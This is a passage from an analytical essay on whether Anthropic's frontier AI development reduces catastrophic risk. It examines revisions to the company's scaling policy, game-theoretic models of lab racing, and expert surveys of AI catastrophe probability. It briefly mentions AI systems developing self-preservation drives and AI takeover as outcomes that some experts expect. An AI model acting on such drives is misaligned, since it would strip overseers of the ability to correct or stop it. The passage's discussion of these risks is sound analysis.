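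Mowshowitz objects to combining the two effects at all. In his view, Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and it encourages others to join both races. He thinks this is a poor trade if the best current safety practices are still inadequate, particularly since Amodei concedes that a company can have some influence without being first. This matters because a company close behind the leader might keep much of the influence and cause less acceleration. Nobody has estimated how much influence it would keep or how much acceleration it would still cause.

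### Commitments kept and changed

If rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, they may also copy its retreats, so the company's record on its own commitments is part of the evidence about its influence. The largest change came in February 2026, when the third version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped the commitment to pause if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The policy also made protecting models against theft by the most capable states a recommendation for the whole industry instead of something Anthropic promised to achieve alone.

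The company's reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly told Time magazine that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

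This is the replacement claim again, used as a reason to promise less. It also bears on the size of the influence effect, because after more than two years of setting an example, Anthropic judged that it could not rely on its competitors to match the strictest safeguards it had planned. Competitive pressure had evidently changed Anthropic's policy, regardless of how much Anthropic had influenced its competitors' policies.

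Whether the company broke a promise is more disputed. Karnofsky, who led the revision, replies that Anthropic could always change the policy and had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund trace how this escape clause broadened. The first version covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. Under the second, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections.

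Others had understood the commitment very differently. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The new policy also describes the previous version as committing Anthropic to acceptable levels of risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which is hard to reconcile with the defence that the commitment had always depended on what others did.

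Karnofsky has a better argument on the merits of the change. He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and that the old policy had begun to distort Anthropic's assessments of risk. Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. They first reacted negatively to the revision, but came to think it was better to admit the constraints than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They still worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Anthropic's influence would then have helped to weaken such policies as well as to spread them.

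Critics also accuse Anthropic of weakening the policy quietly before 2026. The changelog at the end of the current policy document allows a partial check:

- In March 2025 the company recorded that it would no longer define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. It said the rule added unnecessary complexity, because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.
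- In May 2025, the month in which it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard. It argued that few employees would be able to steal a model and that the threats in question mostly did not depend on theft.
- The 2023 version had promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. The changelog has no entry for the removal of this promise.

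The first two changes and the reasons for them are therefore on the public record, although readers had to look for them. The third change, which concerned the preparation that would have made a pause possible, supports the charge of quiet removal.

The charge most relevant to acceleration is that Anthropic broke a promise not to push the frontier. The same critic in the LessWrong discussion believed this, but many employees disputed it. Another commenter mentioned early investors who had believed Amodei when he told them that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. Anthropic's published statements from 2023 were weaker. It withheld most of its capabilities research and delayed the first Claude, but *Core views on AI safety* contained no promise to stay behind other companies. Evidence for a stronger promise comes from people's memories of private conversations, so outsiders cannot easily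 settle what Amodei said. Anthropic no longer shows that earlier restraint, however, and in November it released the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index.

According to the critic, employees had answered this complaint by contrasting any vague promises about the frontier with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment. Dropping the pause commitment therefore damaged trust in more than one promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats trust as the central question about the revision. Anyone estimating the company's future influence has to allow for the chance that it will revise its present commitments too.

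Williams and Freund found that the revision did not lower any safeguard already in place. In the new policy, Anthropic also makes three promises that depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case for their own models, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if it must. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard at reasonable cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. With OpenAI so close on Epoch's index, Anthropic would find it hard to show the clear lead that the first promise requires.

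The company also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. By May 2026 it had met its goals of starting two ambitious security projects and writing an internal report on data retention (Anthropic, 2026). It had postponed the first phase of the security projects from May to September to put more effort into basic security, and had decided against setting a further goal on data retention. It hopes other developers will publish similar lists. Counting how many do would be a fairly simple test of influence, provided no government required the lists first.

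### The world without the lab

Each of these cases depends on what other companies would have done without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat this kind of problem as one of missing data. A doctor who gives a patient treatment A never learns how that patient would have done on treatment B. Recording more patients in the same way does not help, because each patient's outcome on the other treatment is still missing. Only different data or assumptions about the missing outcomes can help.

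Medical researchers partly solve this problem by assigning treatments at random to many patients and comparing the groups. The standard analysis assumes that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome, but Anthropic's influence, if it exists, consists of such effects on other companies. All its major competitors have seen its policies and competed with it for staff and customers, and there is only one AI industry, so researchers have no unexposed group for comparison. Even the outcome with Anthropic present is still unknown, because the catastrophe at issue has not happened, so researchers have to use substitutes such as the number of companies with safety policies.

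Assumptions can fill the gap, but the more a researcher assumes to reach a conclusion, the less reason others have to believe it. Manski calls this the law of decreasing credibility. Dominitz and Manski illustrate it with an American election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4 percent of the people contacted answered, and 54.4 percent of those who did supported Donald Trump. If one assumes nothing about the rest, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 percent. If one assumes they were just like the people who answered, it was 54.4 percent. Pollsters conventionally report the second kind of figure, which gets almost all its precision from the assumption.

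An intermediate approach is to assume that the missing people differ from the others by no more than a certain amount, which economists call a bounded-variation assumption. For example, if support for Trump among those who did not answer was within 5 percentage points of 54.4 percent, his overall support was between about 49 and 59 percent. This range is less precise than a single number but easier to believe. Someone still has to justify the 5 points, and evidence from past elections may not be enough, because conditions change.

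### From a number to a range

The same method works for influence. This estimate covers only the 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic. For simplicity, it treats them as equal sources of all the risk that would exist without Anthropic. Anthropic's influence through this channel then reduces that risk by the share of the 11 that adopted a framework because of Anthropic, multiplied by the proportion of its own risk that a company removes by having one. All the figures below except the 11 are illustrative.

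| Assumptions | Adoptions due to Anthropic | Risk removed by each framework | Influence effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks do no harm | 0 to 11 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| METR and governments would have persuaded 6 to 9 of the companies anyway, and frameworks help modestly | 2 to 5 | 2 to 10% | 0.4 to 4.5% |
| No company would have acted without Anthropic, and every framework removes a tenth of the risk | 11 | 10% | 10% |

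The assumptions in the bottom row give a single number, but Karnofsky's account of METR's role makes the first of them hard to believe. The top row is almost certainly true but almost useless. The middle row is more informative, and a critic can dispute its limits one at a time. Someone who thinks the Seoul commitments explain nearly every framework could attribute fewer adoptions to Anthropic, and someone who thinks the frameworks change little in practice could assign a smaller benefit to each.

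Suppose the evidence also allowed a range for acceleration, with Anthropic's presence raising the remaining risk by 1 to 5 percent. Combined with the middle row, the most favourable values imply that staying lowers the total risk by roughly 3.5 percent, and the least favourable that it raises the risk by about 4.6 percent. Even these fairly narrow ranges do not determine whether the company's presence helps. Other channels of influence could make staying look better, and a stronger competitive response could make it look worse.

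Dominitz and Manski call it "dueling certitudes" when people hold strong, conflicting beliefs that lack a credible foundation. Amodei's statement that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy" goes further than the public evidence allows, and so would a confident claim that Anthropic has made the world more dangerous. The evidence suggests that Anthropic has had some influence on what companies promise and much less on what they do. It is plausible that Anthropic has also accelerated AI development, but this effect is poorly measured.

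The most useful new evidence would come from inside the rival companies, because more counts of safety policies or benchmark scores would not narrow these ranges much. An investigator with access to the companies' staff could ask why OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks, who proposed them, and whether the people involved discussed Anthropic. Records of release decisions could show whether managers released a model earlier because they expected one from Anthropic. The Atlantic's reporting on ChatGPT is a rare example of this kind of evidence, but it concerns a decision made four years ago in a much smaller industry.

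## Working out how rival developers respond

A lab deciding whether to slow down has to predict how its rivals would react. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is a way to work this out from what each lab stands to gain and lose.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs each choose either to race, developing AI as fast as they can, or to pace, developing it more slowly. If only one lab races, it gets a payoff of 10 and the other gets 0. If both make the same choice, each gets 5. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each lab's payoff, whichever lab causes it. The probability of a catastrophe is zero if neither lab races, *q*₁ if one does and *q*₂ if both do. The numbers are illustrative.

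A lab's expected value is its earnings minus 100 times the chance of catastrophe:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab paces | 5 | 0 − 100q₁ |
| Lab races | 10 − 100q₁ | 5 − 100q₂ |

A pair of choices is stable if neither lab could do better by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. Mutual pacing is stable if 5 is at least 10 − 100q₁, which means

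100 × q₁ ≥ 5

Mutual racing is stable if 5 − 100q₂ is at least 0 − 100q₁, which means

100 × (q₂ − q₁) ≤ 5

When *q*₁ is 6 percent and *q*₂ is 8 percent, mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable. If both labs pace, each gets 5, and a lab that broke away would get only 4. If both race, each gets −3, and a lab that slowed down alone would get −6. If *q*₂ rises to 12 percent, each lab gets −7 from mutual racing but still −6 from slowing down alone, so each would rather pace whatever the other does, and only mutual pacing is stable.

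Whether restraint lasts depends on how much danger a single racing lab creates, but whether a race lasts depends on how much danger the second lab adds. This is because a lab that slows down alone during a race can remove only the danger it adds.

| | Second racer adds less than 5 points | Second racer adds more than 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| *q*₁ below 5% | Only mutual racing is stable | One lab races and the other paces |
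| *q*₁ above 5% | Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both stable | Only mutual pacing is stable |

In the top right cell, where *q*₁ is 3 percent and *q*₂ is 10 percent, a lab would race if its rival paced but pace if its rival raced. This is the only cell in the table where a lab could make its rival slow down by racing.

Where both outcomes are stable, a lab's choice depends on how far it trusts its rival to pace. With *q*₁ at 6 percent and *q*₂ at 8 percent, a lab that paces gains 1 if its rival also paces and loses 3 if its rival races, so it should pace only if it is more than 75 percent confident that the rival will. Some lab leaders have described their situation in similar terms. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable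 agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

### When a dilemma becomes a coordination problem

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. This game corresponds to the top left cell. If *q*₁ is 2 percent and *q*₂ is 4 percent, a lab that races gets 8 instead of 5 when its rival paces, and 1 instead of −2 when its rival races.

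Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out when this dilemma turns into a coordination problem, in which mutual restraint is also stable. Their report, for the American research organisation RAND, is about two countries, such as the United States and China. The first to build AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. A country that holds back while the other accelerates still arrives first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

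(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination problem when *c* is larger than the left side. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If *A* is 10, *B* is 0 and the slower country has no chance of winning, the gain is 5, as in the two-lab game. If the slower country still wins a fifth of the time, the gain is only 3, and restraint becomes stable at a lower level of danger.

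In this model, one country's acceleration is enough to bring the full harm, which is equivalent to setting *q*₁ equal to *q*₂. Neither country can then reduce the danger by slowing down alone, so mutual racing is stable however large the harm. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added risk. In the example with *q*₂ at 12 percent, the added risk is enough that mutual racing is no longer stable.

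They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. If mutual restraint leaves the countries better off than mutual acceleration in the meantime, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because a country that breaks an agreement has longer to suffer the other's response. But countries can respond only to breaches they can detect, so an agreement needs some means of verification.

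The boundary also depends on how bad a catastrophe seems compared with winning. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a similar model in which nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dilemma ends when the chance of catastrophe reaches 10 percent, and for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad, at 1 percent. One reader replied that a person in charge might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could let them live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. So even if two labs agree on every probability, one could face a prisoner's dilemma while the other does not.

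### Giving up safety for speed

Real labs can also choose how carefully to race. Formal work on this choice largely begins with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Gan traces the wider family of models to economists' work on patent races from the late 1970s onwards.

In this early model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The probability that this AI is safe equals the winner's level of safety. The teams also have a level of "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe AI would be as bad as a catastrophe.

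Suppose capabilities vary between 0 and 1 and no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. With an enmity of 1, the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the chance is zero.

This result is relevant to Amodei's concern about authoritarian states. A lab that thinks such a state's success would be nearly as bad as extinction has high enmity, and in this model it will accept more danger to win. The concern may therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even if it is entirely justified.

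Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that more firms make the race faster and riskier, also identify a critical number of firms. Below that number, each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explained to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The two labs in the example that race for −3 each are in the same position.

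The effect of extra money also changes at the critical number of firms. Below it, more resources for each firm can make the race safer, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they make the race more dangerous. Askell and Carlsmith's point that commercial revenue supports Anthropic's mission is therefore stronger if the company has few competitors.

In the same model, if a firm can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Anthropic's promise to pause was roughly this kind of commitment. Because the company dropped it, rivals would be harder to convince if it made a new one.

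### Capability, safety and the gap between them

Labs can speed up and slow down many times, and safety research advances while they do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model this process with two firms that care only about profit:

1. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the total of its progress so far.
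2. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A firm that keeps racing will eventually outrun it.
3. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold there is a hazard that grows with the gap. A pause does not end the danger immediately, because the hazard continues until safety catches up.
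4. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability rises.

Pacing at the threshold means moving at speed *g*. If both firms race instead, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm whose rival will race in any case gains (1 − g)α from its own extra speed. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing forever exactly as costly as the changing hazard does. Three regions follow:

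- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. The danger is too small to outweigh the extra profit.
- If it is between the two gains, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. A leader does better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle region. For each unit of current profit, permanent pacing is worth 0.4 to each of two equal firms and permanent racing about 0.345, so both would prefer to pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the firm gets 0.3396 instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. The loss is only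 about 1.5 percent, but it is enough to make a purely profit-seeking firm race.

Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because a firm gives up less profit by pacing. If *g* is 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A lab that speeds up safety research could therefore make mutual pacing easier to sustain, even if no rival copied its practices. But the speed of safety research is an input to the model, so the model cannot show whether a frontier lab would have this effect.

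The pacing outcome is less welcome to a lab that wants to lead, because the leader has to wait while its rival catches up. If safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, so the firms need to start pacing before safety falls too far behind. A lab that values its lead as a source of influence would have to give it up to get the restraint it says it wants.

### Hidden models and trust

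Labs develop and use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm can see its rival's capability. A firm that secretly races builds up a lead during the delay and keeps much of the benefit even if its rival then races in response. In the middle region, firms can therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

Firms can tolerate more secrecy when racing is more dangerous, because they have less to gain by cheating. With the same values of α, β and *g*, and a constant hazard of 0.6 above the threshold, the formula gives a longest workable delay of about 0.09 in the model's arbitrary units of time. With a hazard of 0.9, it gives about 0.61.

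Embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased AI models. But evaluators at Anthropic alone would not show Anthropic what OpenAI was building. Mutual racing also remains stable in the model however short the delay, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of catastrophe rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities. The conclusions differ because these teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep watching each other and respond to a breach.

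In *Racing to Ruin*, the July paper, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If firms learn of a stop slowly, an endless race can sustain itself, and catastrophe is then certain.

They also consider firms that suspect each other of being a type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until catastrophe. If it is moderate, they may stop immediately or race to the end, and if it is high, endless racing between two rational firms becomes very unlikely. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm because it tempts each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If Karnofsky is right that too many developers do not care about the risks, the industry would be near the low end of trust. That would explain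 why a careful lab stays in the race, although in this model the race still ends in catastrophe.

### Why greater danger may not deter anyone

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* begins much later, when two players can each deploy AGI and have to decide whether to go first. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the expected values are:

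Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is therefore better whenever πV is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

For example, let π be 90 percent, *I* be 9 and *D* be 1,000. A player prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 10, but deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds about 121. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If *V* is 50, leading is worth −64 and following is worth −100, so each player would rather deploy first than follow. Doubling *D* raises the upper figure to about 232 and leaves the lower one at 10. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country can avoid destruction by holding its fire as long as the other side does the same, so it has more reason to wait if war would be more destructive.

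The two-lab game shows which assumptions produce this result. Tan's comparison corresponds to the column in which the rival races, with *q*₁ equal to *q*₂. Racing is then better by exactly 5, whether the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent or 60 percent. In the column where the rival paces, the comparison depends on the chance of catastrophe. Pacing gives a lab 5, while racing gives it 4 if *q*₁ is 6 percent and −10 if *q*₁ is 20 percent.

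Danger therefore does not deter a lab from racing if its rival will go ahead anyway and its own racing adds nothing to the risk. Fudenberg and Koh's September model relaxes the first assumption by letting both firms hold back. It also partly relaxes the second, because the hazard depends on the more capable firm, so a leader that slows down holds the frontier back until its rival catches up.

At present the industry looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best model within days, and neither company has won a permanent advantage. Tan's model would fit better if a single system could give its owner lasting control. A lab that expects such a system soon has less reason to think its rivals will hold back. Tan also warns that close monitoring could keep the players calm while AGI is far away, but that a player who sees a rival about to finish might rush out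 an unsafe system.

### When nobody knows the hazard

All these models treat the hazard as known. Suppose instead that the evidence only narrows *q*₁ to between 1 and 20 percent. For simplicity, assume that a second racer always adds 2 percentage points to the hazard and that mutual pacing is always worth 5 to each lab.

| *q*₁ | Value of racing alone | Stable outcomes | Confidence in the rival needed to pace |
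|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | Racing only | No level is enough |
| 6% | 4 | Pacing and racing | 75% |
| 10% | 0 | Pacing and racing | 38% |
| 20% | −10 | Pacing and racing | 17% |

At the bottom of the range of hazards, a lab should race whatever its rival does. At the top, it should pace if there is even a one in five chance that its rival will. The lab cannot tell which of these games it is in, and Fudenberg and Koh's model does not resolve this. In their example, the upper boundary between regions is only twice the lower one, so a twentyfold range of hazards could cover all three regions.

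The labs may also disagree about *q*₁, and one optimistic lab is enough to start a race between two. Suppose a careful lab puts *q*₁ at 15 percent and its rival puts it at 2 percent. The rival will race whatever the careful lab does. The careful lab then expects −15 if it paces and −12 if it races, so it races too, even though it thinks the danger is very high.

This gives some support to Anthropic's hope that publishing evidence of danger will influence others. If the evidence raised the rival's estimate from 2 percent to above 5 percent, mutual pacing could become stable. Tan expects even a serious accident to have little effect on the race unless it leads to new rules, but that prediction relies on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. Abraham and colleagues put more weight on shared beliefs. For restraint to last, both sides must recognise the danger, and each must know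 that the other does.

Changing the prize could help even if nobody learns how large the hazard is. Tan proposes that the winner share its gains with the runners-up. In the two-lab game, suppose an agreement reduces the reward for leading alone from 10 to 6 and raises the reward for falling behind from 0 to 4. Mutual pacing is then stable whenever *q*₁ is at least 1 percent, which is true across the whole range. Mutual racing is stable only if the second racer adds no more than 1 percentage point to the risk, so if it adds 2, only mutual pacing is stable. However, somebody would have to enforce the agreement against a winner who might by then be very powerful.

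### Several labs with the same argument

So far both labs have been equally safe. The build-to-steer strategy assumes that one is safer, and more than one lab may believe that it is the safer one. Tan calls the result the "Saviour's Trap". If a player thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's, its advantage from going first increases by

D × (π_self − π_rival)

The catastrophe term no longer cancels out, and a larger *D* now gives the player a stronger reason to move faster. The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, and an accident that frightened everyone could speed up the race.

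Tan cites Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as leaders who have each justified competing by saying they care more about safety than their rivals do. Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google, and Altman has described AGI led by the democratic United States as the only protection against authoritarian alternatives. The model fits Amodei's position less well, since he denies that Anthropic is trying to finish first. But Anthropic still competes at the frontier partly because it does not trust others to lead there.

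In the two-lab game, this belief makes cooperation harder. Suppose each lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent if it races alone, 14 percent if its rival races alone and 10 percent if both race. Pacing still gains a lab 1 if its rival paces, but now loses it 9 if the rival races. A lab will therefore pace only if it is at least 90 percent confident that its rival will too, up from 75 percent when it thought both labs equally safe. Both labs act on this belief, although at least one must be wrong about which is safer.

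The argument can also mislead labs that correctly estimate their own effect. Suppose the rest of the industry creates a 3 percent risk if two careful labs both stay out. If one of them joins the race, the risk rises to 10 percent. If both join, it is 9 percent, because each improves the other's precautions by more than it adds to the competitive pressure. Each lab can then truthfully say that the world is safer with it at the frontier, since the risk would rise to 10 percent if it left, even though the two labs together have tripled the risk from 3 to 9 percent.

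Amodei's standard of success has the same weakness, because it assumes the other labs' presence. Anthropic could meet it while belonging to a group of labs that had made everyone less safe. The other labs' behaviour may also depend partly on Anthropic's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI offers one way out. This works only if a lab accepts that another deserves to lead, and labs in the Saviour's Trap do not believe that. An offer to slow down together is easier for them to accept because neither has to admit that it is less safe. In the example with the 3 percent risk, a lab would be right to stay while the other stayed and also right to propose that both leave.

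## Deciding whether the probability of catastrophe is well defined

In the game between two labs, one lab's optimism about the hazard was enough to start a race. Anyone judging the build-to-steer strategy also has to decide whether the evidence supports a single probability of catastrophe, a range of probabilities or none at all. The answer determines which tests they can use.

| What the evidence supports | What the judge can state (illustrative) | Tests the judge can use |
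|---|---|---|
| One probability | The risk is 19 percent if the lab stays and 20 percent if it leaves | Expected value |
| A range | The risk is between 2 and 40 percent, and staying could lower or raise it by a twentieth | Comparing the options under every probability in the range |
| None | Staying could prevent a catastrophe or cause one | Maximin, minimax regret and robust satisficing |

Maximin chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in each state, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Robust satisficing chooses the option that gives an acceptable outcome across the widest range of plausible futures. These rules need less information than expected value, so a judge who has a probability can still use them as a check. Having no probability is different from assigning a probability of zero, which would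 be a very confident claim.

### What surveys and tournaments have found

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In the 2023 round, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues took part. Katja Grace and colleagues reported that between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the 2024 round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

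AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in a survey in 2023, and only about one in seven did. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions reflected the outlook of people who already feared extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If we take the lower figure of 38 percent for those who responded and assume nothing about those who didn't, the share of all invited researchers who would give at least a 10 percent chance could be anywhere from about 5 to 91 percent. Nonresponse also weakened the election poll.

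Forecasting tournaments give people a reason to be accurate. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, which rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work through their reasons, but it found that neither side moved much towards the other.

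Two newer panels asked about particular conditions. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 round of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Experts made one forecast for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and another for a world where, by 2030, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Its 272 experts completed the study in late 2025.

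| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 22 people who disagreed about AI risk | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% among sceptics, 20% among the concerned |
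| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

The tournament medians appear in Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, an online reference work.

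Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in how the events are defined. The Delphi study counts a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, although humanity would recover from it. In the LEAP question, a permanent AI takeover of the world counts as a catastrophe only if it kills more than a tenth of the population. Both questions include some recoverable disasters and leave out some irrecoverable ones.

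Even so, the two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. The Delphi experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no extra precautions. The chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 85 percent if those risks were independent and about 21.5 percent if they overlapped completely. LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an AI-driven event that killed as few as 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The Delphi study also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy, which may explain part of the gap. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

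Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people attending an event at Harvard nearly the same question as the 2023 survey. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' mean and ten times the researchers' median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates by well-known figures that range from below 0.01 percent, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

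### What disagreement does not prove

A well-founded probability may still exist despite this spread. Two doctors may disagree about a patient because only one has seen the blood test, and they may agree once both have. The same could be true of AI researchers if they differ mainly in what they know.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some support to this explanation. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. Their beliefs formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool people could control and switch off, and one that expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. About 63 percent of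 all respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones.

More reading might therefore reduce the disagreement. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from Field's own fellowship programme. The survey measured agreement with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", so it does not show how far people's probability estimates would converge. After the Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants exchanged arguments, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times that of the sceptics.

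Agreement among researchers would not settle whether the probability is well defined either. If they all said 5 percent because they had read that the median was 5 percent, their agreement would add no evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the framing of questions and the selection of respondents.

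We would have more reason to think the probability is well founded if we could tell whose estimates deserve more weight, and the obvious method is to compare track records. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists performed about equally well overall, so their records give no reason to prefer either group's view of extinction. Longterm Wiki notes that the superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance to an AI achievement at the International Mathematical Olympiad that occurred in July 2025. That is a reason to distrust their low estimates of AI risk, but AI could improve quickly without causing a catastrophe. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people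 who forecast well over five to eight years have different views of long-term risk.

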